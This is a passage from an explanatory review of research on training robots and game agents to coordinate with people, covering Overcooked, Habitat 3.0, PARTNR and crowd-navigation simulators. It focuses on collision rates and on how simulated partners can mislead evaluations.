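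The researchers then had 114 people each play 20 one-minute games with various agents. Teams delivered more soup with a Fictitious Co-Play agent than with a self-play agent, an agent from a group that had trained together, or an agent trained with a human model (p < 0.001 in each case). Participants also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to all three, though only narrowly to the one trained with a human model (p = 0.047). One participant wrote that some partners knew to move around people, while others "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way".

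These results don't show that human data is unnecessary. Strouse and colleagues had recorded only five games per kitchen and used half of that data to fit the model for training. A model fitted to more people might have done better.

Training partners that all learn from the same reward also don't represent people who want something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who wants to make tomato soup in a kitchen that also has onions. The Fictitious Co-Play agent added onions to the tomatoes anyway, which made the soup worthless. The paper proposes including partners with different preferences, even ones that earn less reward.

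Other researchers have tried to make the partners' habits more varied. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested one such method, CoMeDi, with 25 people. In Coordination Ring, it was the only method to beat the average score of people playing with a human expert, 3.25, though the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) still uses the basic approach, training its agent with 16 self-play partners at different levels of skill.

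### Many kitchens instead of many partners

Carroll and colleagues suggested that self-play might work better if one agent had to learn many kitchens, because it could not rely on habits that suit a single kitchen. Jha and colleagues tested this by training agents in new kitchens generated by a program, leaving the five original kitchens out of training.

The first experiments used a simpler game that resembles the doorway. Two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and earn points only when they stand on different green squares. Ordinary self-play agents could coordinate with their copies on who would go where, but failed with agents from other training runs. Fictitious Co-Play agents coped with new partners but failed when the squares moved. Agents trained by self-play with the squares in random places coped with both new partners and moved squares. On the original grid, which they had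 not seen in training, they scored 0.931 with new partners, compared with 0.955 for a perfect agent. Without a memory of earlier steps, they never achieved a positive score.

Jha and colleagues recruited 80 people to play Overcooked with the agents, 40 in the Coordination Ring kitchen and 40 in Counter Circuit. The agents trained in many kitchens outscored the Fictitious Co-Play agents (p < 0.001), even though the latter had trained in the test kitchens. The Fictitious Co-Play agents scored zero with artificial partners in 100 other new kitchens.

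E3T, a different method, scored highest with people. It adds random actions to the partner's behaviour during self-play and trains the agent to predict what the partner will do. But the agents trained in many kitchens collided with people least, so choosing an agent by score alone would have meant more collisions. Participants also rated these agents as more adaptable, and Jha and colleagues observed that they got out of people's way even when doing so lost them points.

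Combining varied kitchens with varied partners was difficult at first. When Jha and colleagues added E3T's random partner to their own method, the average score with new artificial partners in the five original kitchens fell from about 131 to 28. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They trained six partners by self-play in many kitchens, saved early, middle and late versions of each, and trained a new agent with all of them. The new agent also had to predict what the kitchen would look like one step later, which is hard without anticipating the partner.

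The agent learned to treat skilled and weak partners differently. In one Coordination Ring situation, one pot needs one more onion and another needs two. With a skilled partner, the agent tends to use the nearer pot, which needs two, and leave the partner to add the last onion. With a weak partner, it tends to complete the other pot itself so that at least one soup starts cooking.

Zhang and colleagues tested it with 73 people, who each played one game with each of six types of agent. Their agent scored highest, and participants rated it as more adaptive, less frustrating and less often in their way than the others. E3T, which scored highest with people in the earlier study, was not among the six, so we don't know which of the two is better.

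*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) trained agents on 6,000 generated kitchens and tested them in five unseen ones with a human model rather than real people. Tests with a human model are weaker evidence, because the differences Carroll and colleagues found with one shrank when real people played.

Researchers also disagree about why varied training helps. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained an agent partly on situations that an unfamiliar partner might create. They concluded that most failures in Overcooked come from a lack of practice in such situations rather than a deeper difficulty in coordinating, and that the original game is therefore a poor test of coordination. They designed a new version in which practice in every situation is not enough. Some of its tasks require partners to agree on a convention as they play.

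This may be why unskilled partners are useful in Fictitious Co-Play, since a beginner leaves the kitchen in states that an expert never would. The explanation also means that the doorway example covers only some of the failures. A robot may fail with a person who keeps left because it learned the wrong habit, or because it never met such a person in training and so acts arbitrarily.

### What carries over to robots

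Overcooked has no physical bodies, so its collisions have no speed or force and cannot hurt anyone. The reward does not penalise them either. We cannot infer from these studies how often a self-play robot would hit a person, or how much Fictitious Co-Play would reduce injuries. Even the differences in score are specific to the game, because they depend on how many routines a kitchen allows, how much time a misunderstanding wastes and how fast people adapt. Most of the tests also pair one agent with one person, although *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) includes teams of two people and one agent.

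The same problem arises with robots, because it does not depend on the game's grid. A robot that trains only with a copy of itself gets no practice with anything the copy never does, and this gap does not show up in its score with the copy. Training with varied partners can supply some of that practice. Puig and colleagues have used this approach, called population training, for household robots in a simulated home.

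One of the game's findings is also more worrying with physical robots. Participants in Coordination Ring got past the self-play agents by giving way after repeated collisions, losing a few seconds each time. If a person has to learn a physical robot's habits in the same way, the first collision may injure them.

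## Habitat 3.0 and PARTNR: household robots tested with people

Habitat 3.0, a household simulator that Puig and colleagues built at Meta in 2023, puts a robot and a simulated person in a furnished house, counts their collisions and lets a real person control the human figure. *PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024), also from Meta, used the simulator to test robots controlled by language models on chores described in everyday language. In both projects, teams completed more of their tasks when a real person replaced the simulated one. This is at least partly because real people worked around the robots' mistakes, which also makes those mistakes harder to find.

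### How Habitat 3.0 builds a person

The simulated person is a skeleton with a skin. The skeleton has bones and rotating joints, and the simulator uses it to set the posture and check for collisions. The skin is a surface that follows the bones and makes the figure look human in the robot's camera images, but it doesn't affect the physics. Both come from SMPL-X, a statistical model of the human body that describes posture with 109 numbers and body shape with 10. To save time, the simulator stores 12 ready-made bodies.

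To walk somewhere, the simulated person follows a series of points that a path planner picks to avoid the furniture. It turns stiffly on the spot to face the next point, then moves forward while the simulator loops a motion-capture clip of one walking cycle. To pick something up, it keeps its feet still while the simulator blends stored postures to make it reach. When the hand gets to the object, the simulator attaches the two without simulating a grip.

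These shortcuts make the simulation fast. Sixteen copies running on a single graphics card, each with a person and a robot in a house, produce about 1,190 frames a second in total. But the person in these experiments can only walk and reach. They cannot flinch or put out a hand to protect themselves, and because the walk is a looped recording, a knock from the robot would not make them stumble. A collision means only that two shapes touched. The robot is Boston Dynamics' Spot, a four-legged machine with an arm, and the simulator treats it as two cylinders when checking for collisions.

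### Finding and following a person

Puig and colleagues tested whether a robot could find a person in an unfamiliar house and follow them at a distance of 1 to 2 m. The person walks the shortest path to one random point after another, regardless of where the robot is. The robot has a depth camera and a detector that signals whether a person is in view. It also receives the person's distance and direction at all times, even through walls. An episode lasts up to 1,500 steps but ends immediately if the robot and the person collide. The collision rate is the share of episodes that end this way.

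Habitat 3.0 compares a learned policy with a hand-written planner. The planner has a map of the house, moves toward the person until it is 1.5 m away, and backs off when it gets closer. The learned policy has no map and was trained for about 200 million steps.

| | Hand-written planner | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Found the person | 100% | 97% |
| Share of the possible time spent 1 to 2 m away, facing the person | 51% | 44% |
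| Episodes that ended in a collision | 52% | 51% |

The learned policy sometimes backed up or made way in narrow spaces, though nobody had programmed it to. It still hit the person in half the episodes.

The lack of a collision penalty in the robot's reward is probably not the main reason it collides. The robot earns 2 points for each step at the right distance and up to 3 more for facing the person, minus a time penalty of 0.1. A collision ends the episode, so a robot that is following someone loses up to 4.9 points for every remaining step. The hand-written planner, which did not learn from a reward, collided just as often.

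The speed of the simulated person is a more likely reason. The person and the robot both have a top speed of 2.5 m/s, a jogging pace. At that speed, a person who turns and heads for the robot covers the 1 to 2 m between them in 0.4 to 0.8 seconds, and the simulated person does not swerve to avoid it.

Later work supports this explanation. Sacco, Scofano and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Ask the Way*, extended Habitat 3.0 to houses with several people. The people follow the ORCA collision-avoidance rule, but with 25% probability they ignore the robot for a whole episode. With three people in the house, a robot trained with Puig and colleagues' learning method hit someone in 80% of episodes. When the people moved at half speed, the rate fell to 49%. Sacco and colleagues explain that three people at full speed crowd the small houses so much that many collisions are unavoidable. A rate measured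 under these conditions is weak evidence of how often a robot would hit people who walk at a normal pace and look where they are going.

Sacco and colleagues' robot asks the people it meets whether they have seen the person it is looking for. In the main experiment, it had the lowest collision rate, 51%, compared with 64% to 76% for robots that could not use the answers. The researchers think that approaching people for directions gave it more practice moving near them. But hiding any one part of the answers during testing raised its collision rate to between 55% and 61%, so practice can't be the whole explanation.

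Real people also took part in this study. Twenty participants worded directions for the robot. In a further test of 100 episodes, the simulation paused whenever the robot asked a question so that a participant could answer. The robot coped well with their vague replies. However, the participants supplied only words, and the bodies the robot had to avoid were still simulated.

A collision rate can also fall because the robot fails to find the person and so has fewer chances to hit them. When Puig and colleagues trained a policy without information about the person's position, its collision rate was 48%, compared with 51% with that information, but it found the person in only 76% of episodes.

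### Tidying up with familiar and unfamiliar partners

In Puig and colleagues' other task, a robot and a person tidy a house together by moving two objects to new places. The robot receives the coordinates of the objects and their destinations, and the person's distance and direction, but no information about the person's intentions. The team succeeds if both objects are in place before time runs out. The robot gains 10 points for finishing the task and 5 for each object picked up or put down correctly. It loses 5 for a collision, which also ends the training episode.

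The policy chooses from a list of skills, such as going to the fridge or picking up an apple. It can also move the robot a little forwards or backwards, or turn it slightly. Whenever the robot comes within 1.5 m of the person, the simulator interrupts the current skill and the policy chooses again, so the robot has a chance to make way.

Puig and colleagues trained six versions of the robot that differed only in their partners. One learned alongside a single partner that was also learning. Another learned alongside eight such partners, each of which started from different random settings. The other four trained with scripted partners:

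- one partner, who always moves the same object
- two partners, one for each object
- three partners, the third of whom moves both objects
- four partners, the fourth of whom stands still.

Habitat 3.0 then tested every robot in unfamiliar houses, both with its training partners and with a mixed group of ten: three partners from the training with a single learned partner, three from the training with eight, and the four scripted ones. The collision rate in this task is the share of episodes in which the robot and the person collide at least once.

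| Training partners | Success, training partners | Success, test group | Collision rate, training partners | Collision rate, test group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One learned | 98.5% | 50.9% | 12% | 25% |
| Eight learned | 92.2% | 48.5% | 15% | 26% |
| One scripted | 91.2% | 50.4% | 9% | 23% |
| Two scripted | 66.9% | 70.2% | 10% | 15% |
| Three scripted | 77.8% | 71.8% | 12% | 17% |
| Four scripted | 72.4% | 71.3% | 9% | 16% |

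The robot trained with one learned partner moved one object and left the other to its partner. This worked well with test partners who took the other object, but usually failed with those who went for the same one. The robot trained with one scripted partner was even more predictable, almost always succeeding with some test partners and almost never with others. An average success rate of about 50% is therefore misleading, because hardly any pair succeeded half the time.

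Training with eight learned partners did not help, because the partners were too similar. Puig and colleagues had hoped that different random settings would produce different habits, but the partners mostly concentrated on one of the two objects. This may be because all eight learned alongside the same robot, so they could all settle into the same division of work, with the robot taking one object and the partner taking the other. The robot learns little more from eight partners who leave it the same object than from one. In Fictitious Co-Play, by contrast, the partners learn in separate runs and stop learning before the new agent trains with them.

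Training with two simple scripted partners helped the robot more than training with eight neural networks, because the researchers had made sure that the scripts differed. Adding a third and a fourth script changed little. The robots trained with several partners were more flexible, but they succeeded less often with their own training partners than the robot that had specialised in one partner did with its own.

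The results for the test group probably overstate how well the robots handle unseen partners. Puig and colleagues estimate that each robot had already met about a third of the group in training, and the robot with four scripted partners had met all four of them. The partners in the group also differ mainly in which objects they move. Puig and colleagues suggest adding other differences, such as walking speed.

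Collisions rose along with failures. For the robot with one learned partner, the collision rate went from 12% to 25%. The robots collided less with the scripted test partners than with the learned ones. Puig and colleagues believe this is because scripted partners stop once they have done their share, while learned partners keep wandering, which the reward doesn't penalize.

Choosing a robot by its success score alone can favour one that collides more often. In a further experiment, Puig and colleagues retrained the robot with three scripted partners but removed its small movements forwards and backwards and its slight turns. Its success with the test group rose from 71.8% to 76.8% because it no longer spent time making way for people, but its collision rate rose from 17% to 33%.

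All these robots had perfect skills, navigating with a map of the house and picking up objects instantly. Puig and colleagues replaced these skills with learned ones that used only the robot's sensors, without retraining the policy that chose between skills. Success with the three training partners fell from 77.8% to 41.1%, and the robot and person together took longer than the person would have taken alone.

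### Thirty people at the keyboard

Puig and colleagues then let 30 people control the human figure with a keyboard and mouse. After a short training session, each participant tidied a house ten times alone, ten times with the robot trained with one learned partner, and ten times with the robot trained with three scripted partners. The researchers varied the order because people get better at the task with practice.

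| | Alone | Robot trained with one learned partner | Robot trained with three scripted partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to finish | 1,253 | 937 | 1,015 |
| Relative efficiency | 100% | 134% | 123% |
| Share of objects moved by the robot | None | 36% | 44% |
| Collision rate (95% confidence interval) | None | 12% (8% to 19%) | 13% (8% to 20%) |

Relative efficiency is the number of steps a person needs alone divided by the number the team needs, so 1,253 / 937 gives 134%. The formula printed in the paper instead divides the person's solo steps by either the team's steps or the maximum number of steps allowed, whichever is larger. No team can go over the maximum, so the divisor would always be the maximum and the result could never exceed 100%.

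Working with either robot took significantly fewer steps than working alone (p < 0.0001 for each), and every episode ended in success. With the simulated test group, the same robots had succeeded in only 50.9% and 71.8% of episodes.

The robots had not improved, but people worked out which object the robot was after and took the other one, or moved out of its way. The robot that always went for the same object still did so, and people changed their plans when they saw it coming. The 100% success rate therefore does not show this fault, which was clear in tests with simulated partners.

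People probably avoided collisions for the robots in the same way. An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose that robot A fails to give way in 40% of its encounters with a person, and robot B in 10%. Either robot collides with the person only if the person also fails to step aside.

| Person | How often they step aside | Collisions with robot A | Collisions with robot B |
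|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated person who never steps aside | 0% | 40% | 10% |
| Distracted person | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| Attentive participant | 95% | 2% | 0.5% |

In 300 encounters with attentive participants, we would expect about six collisions with robot A and one or two with robot B. That difference could easily be due to chance, yet in a home with distracted people, robot A would hit somebody in a fifth of its encounters. Robot A could even collide less often than robot B if people noticed that it was clumsy and watched it more closely. If they stepped aside for robot A 99% of the time, and for robot B still 95% of the time, robot A would collide in 0.4% of encounters and robot B in 0.5%.

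The participants in Habitat 3.0 were probably more attentive than many people would be at home, because they had only the task to do and the screen showed them markers pointing towards the objects. Someone at home may be carrying laundry, looking at a phone or unable to step aside quickly. But a collision on a screen doesn't hurt, so participants may have tried less hard to avoid one than they would in a real hallway. Virtual reality headsets make the robot seem nearer, and other researchers have used them to test robots in physical care tasks.

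Researchers could measure how much people compensate for the robot by counting how often the person and the robot each give way, because Habitat 3.0 can record the exact paths of both figures. Puig and colleagues counted the robot's evasive movements in the find-and-follow task but did not report the same count for the people at the keyboard.

### Can simulated partners rank robots?

Puig and colleagues accept that their simulated partners don't react as people do, but argue that tests with these partners can indicate which of several robots will do better with people. Such a ranking would be useful even if every score were wrong, because an engineer could discard the worse robots before anyone interacted with them.

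Their evidence is a comparison of two robots on several measures.

| Measure | Simulated group, one learned partner | Simulated group, three scripted partners | Real people, one learned partner | Real people, three scripted partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative efficiency | 106% | 102% | 134% | 123% |
| Share of objects moved by the robot | 45% | 53% | 36% | 44% |
| Success | 50.9% | 71.8% | 100% | 100% |
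| Collision rate | 25% | 17% | 12% | 13% |

The evidence best supports the claim for the share of the work. The robot trained with three scripted partners moved more of the objects in both tests, and in the test with real people its confidence interval (41% to 46%) did not overlap with the other robot's (33% to 39%).

The robots rank in the same order for efficiency in both tests, but neither difference is reliable. In simulation, they differed by 4 percentage points, far less than their results varied from partner to partner. With real people, they differed by 78 steps, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

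In tests with the simulated group, the robot trained with three scripted partners did much better than the other robot on both success and collisions. With real people, the two robots were equal on success and almost equal on collisions, so an engineer could not have relied on the simulated ranking for either measure. This doesn't prove that the robots are equally safe, because the confidence intervals are wide and people may have compensated more for one robot than for the other.

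Two robots are also too few to test a ranking, because a random guess would put them in the right order half the time. Five robots can be ordered in 120 ways, so a correct prediction would be much less likely to happen by chance.

### PARTNR: chores with a language model

PARTNR also compares simulated partners with real ones. It contains 100,000 chores in 60 simulated houses. Some can be done in any order, while others have conditions, such as clearing the candles off a table before bringing the plates, or putting two books next to each other. Some require actions only the person can perform, such as washing dishes.

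A language model controls the robot by choosing one skill at a time. It receives a text description of the rooms, the furniture and the objects found so far, and a list of earlier actions. Chang and colleagues tested two such planners. The larger one, with 70 billion parameters, reasons in writing before each action and had no special training for these chores. The smaller one, with 8 billion, was trained on the larger one's successful runs. The larger model also controls the simulated person.

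Two language models, one controlling the robot and the other the simulated person, needed 3,295 steps on average, while one model working alone needed 2,519. Each of the two repeated chores the other had already done and sometimes undid them. About 21% of their successful actions contributed nothing to the task, compared with 5% for the model working alone. When one model controlled both the robot and the person, with information about what each would do next, they needed only 2,298 steps.

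### How PARTNR's human study worked

An annotation company recruited 129 adults in the United States, who took part in a web browser using a keyboard and mouse. Participants worked alone, with another participant who steered the robot, or with a robot controlled by one of the two planners. A small window showed them what their partner could see. Chang and colleagues used 1,000 validation tasks and 1,000 test tasks, all set in houses that the smaller planner had not been trained in.

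Participants first completed four tutorial tasks, then another in the same house as the real task. If an attempt failed, they read an explanation of what went wrong and could try again, with a limit of three attempts. The researchers kept the successful attempt or, if there was none, the most complete one.

| Team | Steps, validation tasks | Steps, test tasks | Success, validation tasks | Success, test tasks |
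|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 3,047 | 3,938 | 93% | 89% |
| Two people | 2,370 | 2,668 | 93% | 85% |
| Person and larger planner | 4,268 | 4,080 | 91% | 87% |
| Person and smaller planner | 3,443 | 3,403 | 92% | 87% |

According to the paper's summary, people paired with language models needed 1.5 times as many steps as two people and 1.1 times as many as one person alone. These ratios match only the results for the smaller planner on the validation tasks, where people took 3,443 steps with the planner, 2,370 with another person and 3,047 alone. With the larger planner, the ratios on the same tasks are 1.8 and 1.4.

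On the test tasks, people working with a robot that used the smaller planner needed about 14% fewer steps than people working alone. The paper's text says that both planners slowed people down on these tasks too, but its table contradicts this for the smaller one. So whether such a robot helps or hinders depends on the chores and the planner. Two people working together were clearly faster than either human-robot team on both sets of tasks.

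### What the simulated partner got wrong

With the simulated person, the larger planner's team completed 73% of the validation tasks and the smaller planner's team 70%. With real people, the teams completed 91% and 92%, respectively. Chang and colleagues conclude that real people can adapt to a planner's mistakes, while the simulated person cannot recover from them.

This is plausible and agrees with what Puig and colleagues observed, but the repeated attempts make it hard to tell how large the effect is. If a team succeeds 73% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.27³) of succeeding at least once in three attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because a team that fails a chore once is likely to fail it again, but the second and third attempts could still account for much of the improvement.

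Tests with the simulated person also overstated how much the robot helps. In successful runs with the simulated person, the larger planner's robot did about 60% of the work. With real people, it did 16%, and the smaller planner's robot did 26%.

On the test tasks, the planners even ranked differently with a simulated partner than with real people. In simulation, the larger planner's team completed 63% of the tasks, compared with 51% for the smaller planner's team, and was slightly faster. With real people, the two planners tied on success, but teams with the smaller one needed 3,403 steps, compared with 4,080 for teams with the larger one. Chang and colleagues attribute this difference to the smaller planner's speed. It took about half a second to choose an action, while the larger one took about 4.6 seconds. A simulated partner can presumably wait for a slow planner without penalty, while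 a real person carries on with the chores.

This comparison shows that simulated rankings can be wrong when the simulation leaves out something that matters to people, in this case the time they spend waiting. It too covers only two robots, so it doesn't show that such rankings are usually wrong.

PARTNR measures success, steps, the division of labour and wasted effort, but not collisions. A robot that brushed against its partner during every chore would score just as well unless the contact slowed it down. The study is therefore useful for finding out whether people and robots can work together, but not whether they can do so safely.

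### Watching the partner or predicting them

Giving the robot more information about its partner might remedy poor coordination. Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, tested this on PARTNR's 1,000 validation tasks with four language models, using the same model for the robot and the simulated person each time. PARTNR's standard setting unrealistically lets the robot also access everything the simulated person sees, so they first limited each to its own view.

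They then tried three additions, separately and in every combination:

- When both were in the same room, each received a short description of what the other was doing, such as walking or picking up an apple.
- When both were in the same room, they pooled what they knew about the positions of objects.
- Before choosing an action, each had to predict the other's next action.

Seeing what the partner was doing reduced wasted effort for all four models. Pooling knowledge about objects saved up to 25% of the steps but had little effect on success. Predicting the partner's next action lowered success in 15 of 16 comparisons. The prompt for these predictions also listed the partner's available actions, and its extra length may have contributed to the decline.

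Even with complete information about the objects in the house, the two Llama models in the study wrongly predicted the type of their partner's next action more than half the time. In some of the correct predictions, the model had only identified what its partner was already doing.

These models did better when they reacted to what the partner was visibly doing than when they guessed what it would do next. Observing the partner would be harder for a physical robot, which would have to recognise from camera images that someone is reaching for an apple. Szlatincsán and colleagues took descriptions of the partner's behaviour directly from the simulator, so they were always correct. The partner was also another copy of the same language model, so the study doesn't show whether the robot would predict a real person any better or worse.

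## Crowd navigation: simulated pedestrians who give way

In Habitat 3.0's find-and-follow task, the simulated person kept walking regardless of the robot. In simulators for crowd navigation, pedestrians usually step aside. *NavIsaacLab* (Xia, Bao and colleagues, 2026) compares seven earlier simulators, five of which move their pedestrians by the social force model or by reciprocal collision avoidance. A robot trained among pedestrians who step aside can learn to rely on them to do so, and a test with the same pedestrians will not reveal that reliance.

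### Two rules for stepping aside

The physicists Dirk Helbing and Péter Molnár proposed the social force model in 1995. It treats a pedestrian's wishes as if they were forces. In a common version, the pedestrian's acceleration is

a = (v₀e − v)/τ + Σ A·exp(−d/B)·n

The first term is the attraction to the goal. The pedestrian would like to walk at speed v₀ in direction e, and corrects the difference from the current velocity v over a time of about τ. The second term adds up the repulsion from every other person and obstacle. Each one pushes the pedestrian directly away, in direction n, with a strength that depends on A and falls off with the gap d at a rate set by B.

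Suppose v₀ is 1.3 m/s, τ is 0.5 s, A is 5 m/s² and B is 0.3 m. A robot 1 m away pushes the pedestrian back at 0.18 m/s², which is hardly noticeable. At 0.2 m the push is 2.6 m/s², enough to cancel a stationary pedestrian's attraction to the goal. A simulated pedestrian who heads straight for a parked robot will therefore settle about 20 cm in front of it, unless something nudges them to one side.

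Reciprocal collision avoidance works with velocities instead of forces. Each party checks whether the current velocities would lead to a collision within a few seconds. If so, it finds the smallest change in their relative velocity that would prevent the collision and makes half of that change itself, leaving the other half to the other party. This works well when everyone follows the rule, because nobody swerves further than necessary.

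### One planning step with a person looking at a phone

A robot and a person, each 0.6 m wide, approach each other on the same line and will meet in 3 seconds. To pass without touching, their paths must be at least 0.6 m apart. The robot plans to move 0.3 m sideways, at 0.1 m/s, and relies on the person to move the other 0.3 m. But the person is looking at a phone and doesn't move aside. If the robot kept to this plan, they would collide, with their widths overlapping by 0.3 m.

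Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao (2026) explain in *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* that a robot normally carries out only the first step of its plan, then observes what happened and plans again, typically about ten times a second. At the second planning step, the robot finds that 0.3 m is still missing and again takes on half of it.

| Time since the first plan | Clearance the robot is on course to supply | Still missing |
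|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| 0.1 s | 0.45 m | 0.15 m |
| 0.2 s | 0.525 m | 0.075 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.59 m | 0.01 m |

Within half a second, the robot has taken over almost the whole correction, and a small safety margin covers the last centimetre. Replanning therefore makes up for the wrong assumption about who gives way, provided the robot detects the person early enough. If the person steps out of a doorway half a second away, even a robot that assumes the person won't give way would have to move sideways at 1.2 m/s. A wheeled robot has to turn first, so it would probably have to brake and rely on the person looking up.

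### What a learned policy makes of polite pedestrians

A learned policy also chooses a new command several times a second, but it repeats what earned reward in training instead of calculating how much the robot and each person still need to move aside. If simulated pedestrians always moved aside when the robot drove at them, the policy may keep driving at a person who isn't doing so.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot earns 10 points for pushing through a stream of pedestrians and 9 for waiting for a gap. A collision subtracts 10 points and ends the run. If a share q of pedestrians don't yield, pushing through earns 10 − 20q on average, which is better than waiting as long as q is below 5%. In a simulator where everybody yields, q is zero and the robot learns to push through. A larger penalty would not change this, as with the kick in an empty scene. On a street where one person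 in five is looking at a phone and doesn't yield, the same robot would hit somebody in a fifth of its runs.

This may partly explain why Wang and colleagues' policy, trained with social-force pedestrians, collided so much more often with pedestrians that replayed filmed movements. The social-force rule left out people who don't react, much as Uber's software left out people who cross away from a crosswalk.

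### Making the robot invisible

One countermeasure is to make the simulated pedestrians ignore the robot during training. In the social force model, this means leaving the robot out of the repulsive forces that act on each pedestrian. The pedestrians still avoid each other and the walls, but they walk into the robot unless it moves out of the way. Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception*, trained their policy, JESSI, this way so that it would avoid people without relying on them to give way. JESSI steers using laser distance readings and was trained with five pedestrians and three obstacles at a time.

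For the tests, the researchers made the robot visible to the pedestrians again because they considered this more realistic. The main version of JESSI reached its goal in 94.2% of episodes and hit a person in 0.0%. But this doesn't show that the robot would be safe among people who ignore it, because the simulated pedestrians were also avoiding the robot. The nine other policies in the comparison rarely hit anyone either, with rates of 1.1% or less.

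A second set of tests, in an open space with stationary, person-sized figures as obstacles, suggests how much the pedestrians contributed to avoiding collisions. None of the twelve policies hit a moving pedestrian, but two older policies, CADRL and SARL, hit a stationary figure in 36.3% and 20.0% of episodes. Van Der Meer and colleagues explain that these two policies rely entirely on a person detector, which sometimes missed the stationary figures. The detector may have been better at finding people who moved, but a moving pedestrian can also step out of the way of a robot that hasn't detected them.

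Van Der Meer and colleagues could have separated the robot's skill from the pedestrians' help by also testing the policies with the robot invisible to the pedestrians. They also didn't train a version of JESSI with the robot visible, so we don't know how much training with an invisible robot improved it. They ran the policy on two real robots, but their paper gives no success or collision counts for them.

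The drawback is that a robot trained among simulated pedestrians who never make room for it doesn't learn that people respond to it. If it needs a gap of 1.2 m and the people in front of it leave 1 m, it will wait or take a detour, even though real pedestrians might have let it through. It may also fail to learn useful signals, such as edging forward to show that it wants to pass.

It is unclear how timid this makes a robot in practice. Wang and colleagues' replayed pedestrians also ignored the robot, yet the policy trained with them did best among pedestrians who responded to it. One compromise, used by Sacco and colleagues, is to mix simulated people who respond to the robot with others who ignore it. This gives the robot an incentive to check whether someone is yielding before relying on them to do so.

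### The freezing robot problem

In a dense crowd, an overly cautious planner may classify every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stands still or makes pointless evasive movements. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause called this the freezing robot problem in 2010.

Growing uncertainty is one cause. Suppose a robot's centre can move within a 3.4 m width of a corridor, and two people are walking towards it side by side. Each blocks 1.2 m, so 1 m remains free. But the robot can't predict their positions exactly. If its uncertainty grows by 0.2 m on each side per second, each person blocks 2 m in its prediction for two seconds ahead. Together they can then block the whole width, even though there is room to pass.

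Better prediction would help in this corridor, but Trautman and Krause argued that it is not enough. In a crowd dense enough to leave no gap, the robot would find no way through even if it could forecast perfectly where everyone would walk if the robot weren't there. People cross such crowds because others make room for them, so Trautman and Krause proposed that the robot predict its own movement and everyone else's jointly, including how they make room for each other.

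Training with simulated pedestrians who give way brings back the assumption that people will cooperate. A robot runs into people if it expects too much cooperation and gets stuck if it expects none. The right amount to expect depends on the person, so a fixed rule, such as expecting everyone to do half of the avoiding, cannot be right for everybody.

Van Der Meer and colleagues saw freezing in one planner they tested, which estimates the collision risk of many candidate paths. When its uncertainty about people's positions grew too large, every path looked dangerous and the robot ran out of time. This planner kept more than 0.5 m from people for a larger share of its journey than any other policy, but timed out in 18.5% of episodes. The risk estimate can't be the only reason, because the same planner timed out even more often without it, in 26.5% of episodes. In the open space, however, the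 planner timed out more often with the risk estimate (3.3%) than without it (0%).

A robot that freezes can look safe if collisions are the only measure. DWA, a classic planner, hit no people or obstacles in these tests, but it failed to arrive in time in 32.1% of episodes, and in 52.7% in the open space.

### More realistic crowds

Simulators from 2026 try to replace the hand-written rules or make the scenes look realistic. In NavIsaacLab, a model trained on human movement generates each pedestrian's path for the next five seconds from their past path, their neighbours and a map. A second learned model moves a 24-joint body along this path. The body obeys simulated physics, so it can fall over, unlike the walking figures in Habitat 3.0.

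Xia and colleagues compared these pedestrians with ones that had the same bodies but followed paths from the social force model. The learned paths raised the pedestrians' success in reaching their destinations from 74% to 89%, and reduced falls from 5.0% to 1.1% and collisions with others from 17.2% to 7.8%. These results show that the pedestrians walk more competently, but not that they react to a robot as real people do. They may even get out of a robot's way more reliably, which would make them less suitable for detecting a robot that fails to give way.

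Xia and colleagues also trained a navigation policy in the simulator and ran it on a real robot in a school corridor and a crowded lobby without further training. They describe several encounters in which the robot steered round people smoothly. Without knowing how many attempts and collisions there were, we can conclude only that the policy can work.

In *SONG*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) concentrated on appearance. They built 1,000 photorealistic scenes and 500 human figures, and used a language model to generate errands for the figures, such as walking from reception to a desk. The pedestrians avoid each other but never react to the robot, so it alone has to avoid collisions with them.

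The researchers tested four existing navigation policies that had not been trained in SONG, and five people who steered the robot using only its camera view and the direction of the goal. A run succeeded if the robot reached the goal without touching anyone and touched obstacles fewer than five times.

| | Success, easy episodes | Failed by hitting a person, easy | Success, hard episodes | Failed by hitting a person, hard |
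|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoMaD | 21.5% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| NavDP | 12.5% | 47.5% | 3.0% | 34.0% |
| iPlanner | 15.0% | 45.0% | 3.0% | 29.0% |
| SocialNav | 19.0% | 53.5% | 0.0% | 48.0% |
| Human operators | 95.5% | 2.5% | 80.0% | 18.5% |

Pedestrians were only part of the difficulty, since the four policies succeeded in only 23% to 41% of episodes even with no people in the scenes. NoMaD's low rates of hitting people are misleading, because it failed by hitting obstacles in 73.5% of easy episodes and 96% of hard ones, presumably often before it met anyone. Huang and colleagues attribute its higher success rate to its training on real-world recordings, but on the easy episodes it led SocialNav by only 2.5 percentage points.

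Even the human operators hit somebody in nearly a fifth of the hard episodes, perhaps because the robot's top speed was 0.5 m/s, while the pedestrians walked at up to 1 m/s and never swerved. Some of these collisions may have been unavoidable for the robot, and most real pedestrians would have prevented them. SONG therefore overstates how often these policies would hit attentive people, but it exposes mistakes that would go unnoticed if the pedestrians gave way.

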